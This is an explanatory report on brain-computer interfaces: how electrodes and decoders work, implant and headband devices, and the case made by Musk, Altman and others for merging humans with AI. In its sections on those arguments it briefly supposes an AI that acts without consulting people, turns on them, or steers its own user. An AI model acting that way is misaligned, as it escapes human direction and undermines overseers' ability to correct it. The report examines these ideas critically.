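# Brain implant durability and safety, and what they mean for proposals to merge humans with AI

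## What brain implants are and what merging with AI means

A brain implant is an electronic device that a surgeon places in or on the brain to record nerve cell activity, stimulate nerve cells, or both. When a computer turns the recorded activity into commands or sends signals back into the brain, the whole system is called a brain-computer interface (BCI). Jacques Vidal coined the term in 1973 (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-computer interface*). Doctors test implanted BCIs mainly in people who cannot move or speak.

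Some technologists want to go much further and connect healthy people's brains to artificial intelligence (AI) closely enough that people could keep pace with it, guide it or share its power. In this report, a "merger proposal" means any such plan. Supporters often link these proposals to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, because they hope an AI joined to human minds would keep acting in people's interests. How realistic these proposals are depends first on what an electrode in the brain can detect.

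### How an electrode detects a nerve cell

When a nerve cell, or neuron, fires, the voltage across its membrane jumps and recovers within about two milliseconds. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the cell's output fibre to other cells. A given cell's spikes look much alike, so most of the information lies in when and how often the cell fires. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) cites an average of five spikes a second as a common assumption, but some cells reach 500 and others stay silent for ten seconds at a time.

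A metal contact outside the cell can detect a spike because the currents involved disturb the voltage of the surrounding fluid. The disturbance is tiny, at most about a thousandth of a volt right beside the cell, and it fades steeply with distance r:

V(r) ≈ V₀ · e^(−r/r₀), with r₀ ≈ 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre)

At 100 micrometres only about 3% of the signal is left. Heat in the electrode and the firing of other neurons produce random fluctuations of 10 to 20 millionths of a volt. The spike can no longer be distinguished from that noise beyond roughly r₀ · ln(S), where S is the ratio of the strongest signal to the noise. For S = 100, which is optimistic for current electrodes, the limit is about 130 micrometres. A ratio ten times higher would extend it only to about 190. This estimate fits measurements cited by Marblestone and colleagues, in which silicon probes detected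 few neurons beyond 100 micrometres and none beyond 160.

Telling one neuron from its neighbours is harder than detecting that a neuron nearby has fired. In mouse cortex, a sphere 130 micrometres in radius holds some 800 neurons, and their spikes look alike and overlap. Luan, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes*, put the useful distance for separating single cells at about 50 micrometres. *Long-Term Recordings of Multiple, Single-Neurons for Clinical Applications* gives 100 micrometres for electrodes that stay in the brain for long periods. The usual figure of a tenth of a millimetre is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a comfortable working distance. In animals with long-term implants, an electrode that detects any neurons at all typically picks up one or two, and the human brain has about 80 billion. The short range also explains why a thin layer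 of scar tissue or a slight shift of the electrode can end a recording.

### From firing to a cursor or a word

The decoder is the software that translates recorded brain activity into movement, text or speech. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, Liu and Schieber (2020) used a simple one. Two monkeys steered a cursor with four recorded units in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement. (A unit is one neuron, or a few whose signals the electrode cannot separate.) One unit pushed the cursor right, another left, another up and another down.

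Every 10 milliseconds, the computer compared each unit's current firing rate with that unit's usual range. It scored a rate near the bottom of the range as −3, a rate near the top as +3, and rates in between proportionally. It then subtracted the left unit's score from the right unit's to get the cursor's horizontal speed, and the down unit's score from the up unit's to get its vertical speed. For example, if the right unit scored 2.5, the left −0.3, the up unit −0.2 and the down unit −2.3, the horizontal speed would be 2.5 − (−0.3) = 2.8 and the vertical speed would be −0.2 − (−2.3) = 2.1. The cursor would move up and to the right, 37 degrees above the horizontal, at 3.5 screen units every 10 milliseconds, on a screen 1,000 units wide.

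Liu and Schieber assigned the four directions to the units at random, regardless of what each unit did when the monkey moved its own arm. The monkeys took five or six days on average to learn to control one dimension at a time, then another six to nine days to control both together, even though the cursor had to rest on the target for only 50 milliseconds, down from 600 with a joystick. The units changed their firing patterns as the monkeys learned, so some of the adaptation between brain and machine happened in the brain.

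Decoders for human users normally start from what the neurons already do. Many motor neurons fire most when the arm moves in a particular direction, called the neuron's preferred direction. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic result that the sum of these preferred directions, each weighted by its neuron's activity, predicts where a monkey's arm will go. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the decoder's general form as y = Wx + b, where x is the list of measured neural signals, y is the output (a velocity, say), W is a table of weights that the software learns from examples, and b is a constant. The four-unit cursor uses the same formula, with a W of two rows and four columns in which half the entries are zero.

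Decoding speech takes a more complex system. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) recorded from 256 electrodes in the speech part of the motor cortex of a person with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the body). As the participant tried to speak, the software picked out an English phoneme, a basic speech sound, every 80 milliseconds. Language models then turned the string of phonemes into words on a screen. The electrodes picked up attempts to move the mouth and tongue. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing website, stresses that such a decoder intercepts a motor command on its way to the muscles and does not read private thought, which involves other brain regions.

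### The kinds of device

Penetrating implants have needles or threads that go into the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The Utah array is a rigid silicon chip a few millimetres wide with about 100 short needles, each of which records only at its tip. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, uses thin, flexible polymer threads. Khajehnejad and colleagues report that its N1 implant has 64 threads carrying 1,024 electrodes. Only penetrating implants get close enough to follow individual neurons, but to insert them a surgeon has to open the skull and the dura, the tough membrane beneath it, and push them into living tissue.

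Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses sheets of electrodes that lie on the brain's surface. They do far less damage to the tissue, but each contact records the summed activity of about 500,000 neurons, according to Jain and colleagues. Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 is a thin, flexible version that US regulators cleared in 2025 for up to 30 days in the body. The NEO system, from the Chinese company Neuracle, sits further out, on top of the dura.

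A stent is a mesh tube that doctors normally use to prop open a blood vessel. Synchron's Stentrode is a stent 8 millimetres wide and 40 millimetres long with 16 electrodes on it. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) describes how doctors slide it up through the jugular vein in the neck into a large vein at the top of the brain, beside the motor cortex. They don't have to open the skull, but because the electrodes stay inside the vessel, the signal that reaches them is weaker and less specific.

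Sensors outside the skull need no surgery. The most common is the electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which resolves activity to about 10 millimetres and 50 milliseconds, according to *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* (2026). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain and can recover the gist of a story someone is listening to. But it tracks blood flow, which peaks three to six seconds after the neurons fire, and it needs a room-sized scanner.

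Electrodes that record more detail are generally more invasive. In *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) charted the main implanted electrodes by invasiveness and resolution, and found no design that combined low invasiveness with high resolution. Their placements are qualitative judgements, but the steep fading of neural signals with distance also supports this trade-off. Better electronics can recover some detail from a distance, but they cannot make a neuron's spike travel through bone.

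### Recording and stimulation

Implants can stimulate neurons as well as record from them. Current through an electrode makes nearby neurons fire. The most mature example is deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and some other disorders with electrodes far below the cortex. Conventional devices deliver fixed pulses and record nothing. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, are the most successful sensory implants. In the cortex, small currents in the area for touch have given people stable, precisely located sensations that help them handle objects.

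Some BCIs both decode movement and return a sense of touch. Speech systems only record, and their users see or hear what the computer has done. In the landmark studies that Mavrych and colleagues list, stimulation produces a sensation, moves the legs through the spinal cord, or calms a misfiring circuit. None of the studies delivers a fact or an idea to the brain. Plans for a two-way merger therefore have much less evidence behind them for sending information into the brain than for reading it out.

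### Bandwidth

Bandwidth is the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine. Researchers usually measure it in bits per second for cursor control. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a correct choice among N equally likely targets carries log₂ N bits. Liu and Schieber's monkeys chose among eight targets, so each hit carried 3 bits. A user who hit one of eight targets every two seconds would transmit 1.5 bits per second, minus a deduction for misses.

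The usual measure of a speech implant's performance is words per minute, which means little without an error rate. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded one participant's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation. The system got 23.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 9.1% wrong with a 50-word vocabulary.

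More signal detail does not automatically mean more bandwidth. Willett's team used penetrating arrays, and in the same year a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface reached 78 words per minute with an error rate of about 25%. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025) describes this as the first time surface systems overtook penetrating ones in communication speed, but cautions that the penetrating system used a much larger vocabulary. This difference makes the two speeds much harder to compare.

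A user's bandwidth is also different from the data rate of the hardware. By Marblestone and colleagues' figures, sending the full waveform from one electrode takes about 100,000 bits per second, so a device with 1,024 electrodes would produce around 100 million bits per second, while its user may produce one word a second. The Stentrode sends tens of thousands of bits per second, which *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) puts at a hundredth to a thousandth of what penetrating arrays need. We can't infer from that difference how fast a Stentrode user can type.

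### Who has implants now

The people who now live with implanted BCIs are paralyzed or have lost their speech. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page, for example, lists active trials for people with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) from spinal cord injury or ALS and for people with severe speech impairment, as well as a planned trial for people with severe vision impairment. Researchers also record from hospital patients who have electrodes implanted briefly before brain surgery. Many of the best-known results come from studies of a single participant.

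Every claim about what an implant would do for a healthy person is therefore an extrapolation. This extrapolation is difficult partly because the benefit depends on what a person can already do. Most people with severe speech disorders rely on aids that produce 10 to 15 words per minute, so 62 words per minute is a large improvement for them, but it is slower than talking for someone who can speak.

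Most trials so far are feasibility trials, small early studies of whether a device is safe and works at all. A later pivotal trial is meant to give a regulator the evidence it needs to approve the device for sale. Neuralink has implanted devices in more than 30 people. In November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial called LINK, which the company says is the first in the US for an implantable BCI. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and that a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

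### Three meanings of merging

People can mean quite different things by "merging with AI". Asking what would happen if someone switched the connection off helps tell these meanings apart.

In the most modest sense, merging with AI means using a separate AI faster. The person forms a question or a command, the implant sends it to the AI, and the answer comes back on a screen or through earphones. The implant only needs to record brain activity, and a speech decoder connected to a chatbot would already do this for someone who cannot type. If the implant were switched off, the person and the AI would both carry on as before, but they would communicate more slowly.

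Enhancement means a change in the person's own thinking, such as a better memory, quicker reasoning or a new sense. AI might run the implant, but the ability would be the person's, and they would lose it if the implant were switched off. Enhancement would probably require the implant to stimulate the brain as well as record from it. To improve memory or reasoning, the implant would also have to reach brain regions that speech implants don't reach.

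The most ambitious form of merging is a joint system, in which brain and AI would make decisions together and neither could decide without the other. No such system exists, though speech decoders resemble one in a limited way. They produce sentences by combining a noisy string of phonemes decoded from neural signals with a language model's estimates of which words are plausible. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a strong language model can produce fluent text that the neural evidence barely supports, which obscures what the user meant. A user who sees the wrong sentence on a screen can reject it, but in a joint system with an AI much more capable than the person, it is hard to say who could reject a wrong decision.

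The difference matters for alignment. A faster channel lets people instruct and correct an AI more quickly, but it does not change the AI's aims. Enhancement might make the people who oversee the AI more capable. Only the joint system would make human judgement part of how the AI acts. A record in words per minute is evidence only about the faster channel.

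## The case for merging with AI through brain implants

The best-known advocate of merging is Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded Neuralink in 2016. His case starts from how slowly people communicate. At a conference that year, he said that anyone with a phone and a computer is already a cyborg, part human and part machine, but is limited by how fast information gets in and out. Techyes' *Neural lace cyborgs elon musk* reproduces a report of the talk. He proposed a "neural lace", a device that a doctor would inject into the brain. He feared that without such an upgrade, people might become house pets to much cleverer machines. He did not promise to build the device himself, telling the audience, "Somebody's gotta do it, I'm not saying I will," according to BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*.

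### Slow output

Musk had narrowed his complaint by February 2017, when he said in Dubai that merging was "mostly about the bandwidth", particularly for output, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI*. People can take in a picture at a glance, but typing a reply on a phone with two thumbs is slower.

Musk said in 2024 that a person communicates at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day (MuskWiki, *Human–AI symbiosis*). In September 2026 he told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that people peak at about 100 bits per second while computers exchange trillions, so for an AI, talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. The Chinese business site 每经网 reported the remarks in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). At 100 bits per second, a person would need more than 300 years to send the trillion bits a computer could send in one second.

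These are Musk's own estimates, and they imply that the daily average is low mostly because people spend most of the day not communicating. Someone who averaged one bit per second around the clock would send 86,400 bits a day, which takes less than 15 minutes at 100 bits per second. An implant could raise the peak rate. To raise the average by much, it would have to pick up thoughts that people now keep to themselves, and Musk has promised that nothing would leave the brain unless its owner willed it.

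Musk complains that language is "lossy" as well as slow. He means that a speaker compresses an idea into words, from which the listener can reconstruct only an approximation. His example is a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture at once but would need many words to describe even roughly. In principle, a direct link could send the picture instead.

### AI as a third layer of the mind

The fullest statement of the idea is Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay that the blogger Tim Urban published in April 2017 after long conversations with Musk. It describes the mind as having layers, including a limbic system that supplies drives and emotions and a cortex that supplies reasoning and language. Musk wants to add a digital "tertiary layer" consisting of electrodes throughout the brain, connected to a personal AI that runs on remote computers.

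People experience their limbic system's hunger as their own, and Musk expects them to experience the AI's thinking the same way. If the AI solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it, and if it disagreed with a plan, the person would feel torn about the plan. Urban admitted that he could grasp this idea only for moments at a time before he went back to imagining the AI as a separate voice in his head.

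Ramez Naam, a writer on brain interfaces whom Urban interviewed, helped him sort access to knowledge into four levels. At the first level, a person silently asks a question and text appears in the mind's eye. At the second, the person knows the answer a moment after asking. At the third, they can't tell whether a fact came from their own memory or from the network. At the fourth, they understand something as deeply as if they had studied it, and could, for example, discuss *Moby-Dick* without having read it. Naam thought the fourth level might never come, and implant studies offer no precedent for the second or third.

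Musk wants to merge people with AI for safety. He told Urban that if the link is slow, the AI is "just going to go by itself", because people are too slow to be worth consulting. In his view, the more separate the AI is, the more it counts as "other" and the more likely it is to turn on people. A fast enough link would make it part of the person, related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system. The analogy has some force, because the cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system but still spends much of its time satisfying limbic drives such as hunger.

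Urban objected that a person with a whole-brain interface would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk conceded that the interface would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct" and asked what other direction anyone would choose. He also thought the order of events mattered a great deal, and did not want superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged interface. In 2017 he guessed that healthy people could use such devices in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on results in people with disabilities. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* replied, "I say it's not going to happen." Only months of Musk's window remain, and Neuralink's trials are still medical.

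The closest thing to a third layer so far is a demonstration in which a participant in Neuralink's speech trial silently called up Grok, the AI agent from Musk's company xAI, and gave it a task (Губайловский, *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*). This is a real gain for someone who cannot speak, but it is only a faster channel to a separate AI.

### Rivals, pets and colleagues

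Other arguments for merging have little to do with communication. In a 2018 television interview, Musk compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which now live in a few small habitats because a cleverer primate took over the rest. He said that Neuralink's long-term aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it in purely digital form, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. He had made the same point to Urban with a joke about Superman, saying that it is fine if everyone comes from Krypton but a problem if only one person does and he has Hitler's personality. Musk pictured "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" making decisions about the future together and checking one another's power, so that no single AI or owner would dominate.

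Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and now leads it, reached a similar conclusion from a different premise. In *The Merge*, a blog post from December 2017, he reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. Otherwise, he thought, humanity would serve as a "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman thought the merge had already begun, with phones directing people's days and social media feeds determining their moods. He thought it could take different forms. People might plug in electrodes or become "really close friends with a chatbot".

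Altman's argument depends on a conflict of interests between humans and AI, which a fast connection would not by itself remove. Rivals can communicate quickly and still have opposing aims. His merge would work only if it also gave humans and AI shared aims.

The most recent prominent version of this argument comes from D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI. In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, he urged people to "eat the AI". The phrase alludes to an event about two billion years ago, when one cell took in another that became the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies its power. Phoenix counts this among life's major transitions, in which separate entities stop competing and form a new whole. He argued that an AI that stays separate gets smarter and cheaper every week until it replaces people. According to Recall's *Why Humans Should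 Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of the talk, he also hopes that implants will go from about 1,000 connections to perhaps a million, and that people might then learn a language in an afternoon.

Phoenix also explains why he thinks healthy people would agree to surgery. He said that "someone you work with will get it first" and that holdouts would give in, as they did with smartphones, because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". Both remarks appear in a sceptical article on the talk, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). His forecast is plausible if implants do confer an advantage. It is a weaker reason to welcome the change, since people who adopt a device to avoid falling behind may all end up worse off. The analogy with mitochondria is ambiguous too. Mitochondria have lost nearly all their genes to the host cell, and the analogy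 doesn't establish whether humans or AI would be the host.

Some people who don't sell implants share these views. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues more reluctantly that humanity will probably go ahead with advanced AI despite the risks, and will struggle to keep its grasp on the world unless people and machines merge faster.

### Whether Musk still presents Neuralink as a safeguard

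Musk still argues for merging humans with AI, though he no longer makes it his main answer to AI's dangers. In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that human-AI symbiosis would make possible "an AI that is better for humanity". The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* set this beside the purpose stated on Neuralink's website, to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs". Musk had a reason to stress safety in court. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he was presenting himself as its champion, while OpenAI argued that he had accepted a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it.

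The CCTV interview in September is better evidence, because Musk was not trying to win a case there. He said that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment of people and machines. He also acknowledged that current devices fall far short of the bandwidth he has in mind, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

In other interviews that year he offered different remedies. He told *The Economist* in July that AI would surpass human intelligence within about five years and that people would probably not be in charge in ten (also reported in Novak, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, 2026). As a safeguard, he proposed that rival AI companies review one another's models before release (赵, *马斯克最新访谈*). In October, he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he hoped training AI to seek the truth and be curious would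 lead it to find humanity worth keeping (translated in 虎嗅网, *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026).

On 1 December, Musk said that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and that even trillions of people could not match it. He preferred a future in which friendly AIs look after humanity, with people as a last backstop in case the machines prove fragile. Brain interfaces came up only as a way to feed the senses a simulated world. Neuralink was not among the remedies he gave, but this proves little because 虎嗅网 printed only selected passages in its second article, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). His estimate of the gap matters more, because if machines will outthink all of humanity by a factor of millions, a better implant will not let people keep pace and can at most help them to be understood.

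### Two arguments

Supporters tend to run together two arguments that stand or fall on different evidence.

The alignment argument is that brain implants would help AI follow human will more closely. To act as people wish, an AI has to learn what they want, and people have to be able to correct its mistakes. Today they do this by speaking and typing, which is slow and loses much of what they mean. An implant that carried more information would let them convey finer judgements and correct the AI more quickly.

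Musk has defended a strong and a weak form of the argument for merging with AI, and they differ more than he acknowledges. In 2017 he presented the merger as a way to keep AI from turning on people. WatersTechnology's *Resistance Is Futile* quotes him as hoping that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem". He told CCTV that communication would be too slow even if AI were friendly and willing to serve. This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it assumes the goodwill that the merger was originally meant to secure.

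According to the power argument, people with AI as part of their own minds would keep up with machines and have a say in what happens. If enough people merged with AI this way, no government or company could monopolise intelligence. The argument doesn't depend on AI in general having good aims, because widely shared power is supposed to hold bad actors in check, whether human or artificial.

Both arguments rest on five premises:

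1. Implants last for many years, or surgeons can replace them without doing much harm.
2. They are safe enough for healthy people, who have no disability for the implant to relieve.
3. They add enough ability to matter, beyond what a person can already do with a voice, a keyboard and a screen.
4. They arrive before AI has left people far behind, and they reach enough people.
5. The joined system stays under human direction.

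If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. But the premises are linked. For example, safe replacement surgery makes durability less important, and a large benefit would justify a larger risk. Musk's "directionally correct" is a fair reply on the third premise, since half the hoped-for bandwidth might still be worth having, but a poor one on the fifth, since an AI that follows its user only until they seriously disagree is not under human direction.

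The two arguments lean on the premises differently. For alignment, the third premise means that the implant must convey what people value and intend, and a faster cursor might add very little to that. For power, it must make the person more capable, which probably means sending information into the brain as well as out. Durability matters more for power, since anyone whose implant fails loses their place. If the aim is only to teach an AI during its development, a few good years might be enough. The fifth premise is indispensable to both. An AI that steers its user has not learned to follow that person's will, and it has not made them powerful either. (Critics aim most of their fire here.)

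### Whether a small group would be enough

The second and fourth premises would be much easier to meet if only a small group were enhanced. A few hundred well-informed volunteers might accept risks that nobody should urge on the public, and surgeons could operate on them within months.

Such a group could partly satisfy the alignment argument by giving an AI detailed judgements or monitoring its behaviour. But the AI would then learn the will of only a few hundred people. Musk told Wait But Why that linking AI to human will would give a desirable outcome because a large number of people would have shaped it, and that reason no longer applies if only a few take part.

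For the power argument, the answer depends on whose power is at stake. Someone who wants to stay ahead of colleagues benefits most when few others have an implant. But if only a small group has implants, they would not prevent a monopoly on power at all, because that group's superior minds would give it one, a danger Musk illustrated with his joke about Superman.

*How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a way for a small group to become a large one. It describes a scenario in which everyone working at Neuralink receives an implant that makes them smarter, then uses that intelligence to design a better implant, and so on. The loop can't start until someone has built an implant that improves reasoning in healthy people, which is the third premise in its most demanding form. Each new version would also require surgery and a period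 of observation, and smarter engineers could not speed up a year of follow-up.

Altman's version avoids much of this difficulty. If people can merge with AI by befriending a chatbot, the durability and safety of implants don't matter, and anyone with a phone can take part. Altman has nonetheless gone into brain interfaces with Merge Labs, which The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* describes as a direct rival to Neuralink.

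## The case for connecting to AI without brain surgery

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, and several smaller firms want to merge humans with AI without putting electrodes in brain tissue. Their case starts from the fact that hardly anyone has a brain implant. Will Biederman, who developed the chip for Neuralink's first implants and now runs the start-up Bridge Neurotech, estimates that around a hundred people have one (Constantin, 2026, *The pieces are finally in place*).

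If a headband could do an implant's job, two of the five premises behind merging would be easy to satisfy, because people could replace a worn-out headband and a healthy person would risk little by trying one. It would also be easier to reach enough people, since factories can make headbands much faster than surgeons can put in implants. The case for merging would then depend mostly on whether the device adds enough ability to matter.

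### Why advocates think it could work

In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Naomi Bashkansky (2026) argues that companies will have to collect brain data from outside the head, because decoders improve with more training data and few people want a chip in their brain. She left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a San Francisco start-up that trains AI models to turn brain recordings into text. Conduit recorded about 10,000 hours from thousands of people in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*. Bashkansky reports that each doubling of the hours of data brings about the same improvement in how closely the predicted text matches the meaning of what people wrote.

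She also argues that decoding doesn't have to be perfect. A noisy GPS signal can't pinpoint a car's position by itself, but it is good enough for navigation when combined with a map and a planned route. Similarly, a language model given information about what the user is working on would help interpret noisy brain signals.

Her predictions have dates, which is rare in this field. In her 2027 scene, she wears a headband while looking over an AI agent's work, and every ten seconds or so her vague reactions reach the agent as written instructions. By 2030, AI companies train their models to take in encoded thoughts directly, including mental images that are hard to put into words. By 2035, AI feels to her like a sixth sense and another limb. She calls these scenes "optimistic but highly plausible". The three instructions in the 2027 scene total 48 words in about 30 seconds, which is slower than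 talking, so the benefit is mainly that she never has to phrase a request. She also expects Conduit to be working on invasive devices by 2030, for people who want a more faithful reading than a headband can give.

Merge Labs instead argues for covering more of the brain. An electrode picks up only the neurons right beside it, and an implant usually sits in one region. In its launch statement, reproduced by Live Forever Club, the company calls for increasing bandwidth and brain coverage "by several orders of magnitude" while making devices much less invasive. It proposes using "molecules instead of electrodes" and ultrasound. Merge raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects brain interfaces to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and AI to make the interfaces reliable even with "limited and noisy signals".

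### What gets through the skull

Bone conducts electricity badly, so the currents that neurons produce spread sideways before they reach the scalp, and each contact on an EEG cap picks up mixed activity from a wide patch of cortex. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields these currents create. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skull distorts these fields less, so MEG can locate activity more precisely than EEG and still follow it from one millisecond to the next.

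In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), 35 volunteers typed sentences they had just memorised, and a decoder called Brain2Qwerty got 32% of the characters wrong from MEG, compared with 67% from EEG. But the magnetic fields that MEG measures are extremely faint. Kwon and colleagues needed 306 sensors in a magnetically shielded room, and their participant had to keep as still as possible.

EEG and MEG can't follow a single neuron, because only large groups of cells firing together produce a field strong enough to detect outside the head. Better sensors will reduce the noise but can't fully undo the blurring, because the signals from neighbouring patches of the brain have already mixed by the time they leave the head. Both methods also only record, so they can't send anything into the brain.

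Functional ultrasound sends sound pulses into the brain and measures the echoes from moving blood. Active neurons draw more blood, so the echoes map their activity. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that ultrasound reaches many centimetres deep with a resolution of 100 micrometres. A cube 100 micrometres on each side holds nearly 90 neurons at the density of mouse cortex, so this resolution is far finer than that of an EEG cap.

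The weakness, as with fMRI, is that blood flow lags behind neural activity by seconds, a delay that a better probe can't shorten. A person says about ten words in four seconds of ordinary talk, so the blood-flow responses to those words overlap.

The skull also absorbs and bends ultrasound. Bridge Neurotech, which launched publicly in October 2026 with $13.5 million, still plans a wearable device that works through bone. Its first human study is enrolling healthy adults and people who have had part of the skull replaced with materials such as PEEK, a plastic that ultrasound passes through more easily than bone. Comparing the two groups could show how much signal is lost in the bone.

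Merge may avoid that problem by placing its device under the skull. Core Memory reports that Merge's first device might sit on top of the dura, with an external version perhaps coming later. A surgeon has to open the skull to put a device on the dura, so Merge's promise to "avoid implants into brain tissue" does not rule out surgery.

### Molecules and particles

Blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, so Merge Labs hopes to track neurons more directly, with proteins that change the ultrasound signal when the cell containing them is active. A gene therapy would carry the instructions for making these proteins into the neurons. The company hasn't said how it would deliver the proteins, but one of its job adverts mentions "genetic constructs" and describes neurons as the "ultimate application domain" for its molecular sensors and actuators.

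A similar approach might send information into the brain. Sonogenetics delivers genes that make chosen cells respond to focused ultrasound, so a pulse from outside can control them. Rice (2025), in *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*, lists "durable and safe delivery" among the things the field still has to bring together.

No current gene therapy could spread widely enough across the brain, according to Core Memory, and enough of it for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says the work "will probably take many years". The approach would avoid scarring around a needle, but it has a different biocompatibility problem: the brain's immune system might attack the altered cells or the virus that often carries such genes. A gene added to millions of neurons would also be harder to remove than an electrode, which a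 surgeon can take out.

Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto, would use particles instead of genes. In September 2026 it recruited as an adviser Ray Kurzweil, the Google researcher known for predicting that technology will let people go beyond the limits of their biological brains. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a plan in which a person would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, but the cap it displayed was a non-functional mock-up. Before healthy people could use such a system, Subsense would have to show where the particles end up, how long they stay and what they do to the tissue around them.

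### Typed, heard and thought

Published results for decoding text from outside the head depend heavily on what the person was doing at the time.

The best non-invasive decoding results come from typing. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each in an MEG scanner. The volunteers heard a sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text. The decoder, Brain2Qwerty v2, got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% wrong for the best participant. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the decoder's 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods.

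Part of the accuracy comes from a language model that turns the decoder's rough output into sentences. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, the model cut the word error rate from 55% to 39% but slightly raised the share of wrong characters. As with speech implants, fluent output can hide a weak signal. When one participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

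This counts against the GPS analogy. A language model helps most when the user's message is predictable. But if people use such a link to correct an AI, the most important messages are the ones the AI would not have predicted, and for those the model's predictions can push the output away from what the user meant.

The typing results also depend on movement, because the signal comes mainly from the motor cortex, which was moving the volunteers' fingers. A healthy person who is already typing gains nothing from a scanner that recovers the same words with errors, and a paralysed person can't type to train it, as The Next Web (2026) points out. Implants have overcome this training problem. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, two paralysed people only attempted the finger movements, and the system reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words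 wrong.

More data might close much of the gap. According to *Text Without Typing*, the character error rate of Brain2Qwerty v2's first stage fell from about 50% with 20 hours of recordings to about 25% with 90 hours, with no plateau. If the error kept falling by 25 points with every 4.5-fold increase in data, it would reach zero at about 400 hours, which is not believable. If each such increase halved the error instead, reaching 1.6% would take about 37,000 hours. Two data points are too few to show which curve is closer, but 37,000 hours is conceivable for a company that can record 10,000 hours in six months. Pooling people's recordings also helped. For the median participant, the word error rate was 66.5% when the system trained on that person's recordings alone and 47.8% when it trained on everyone's.

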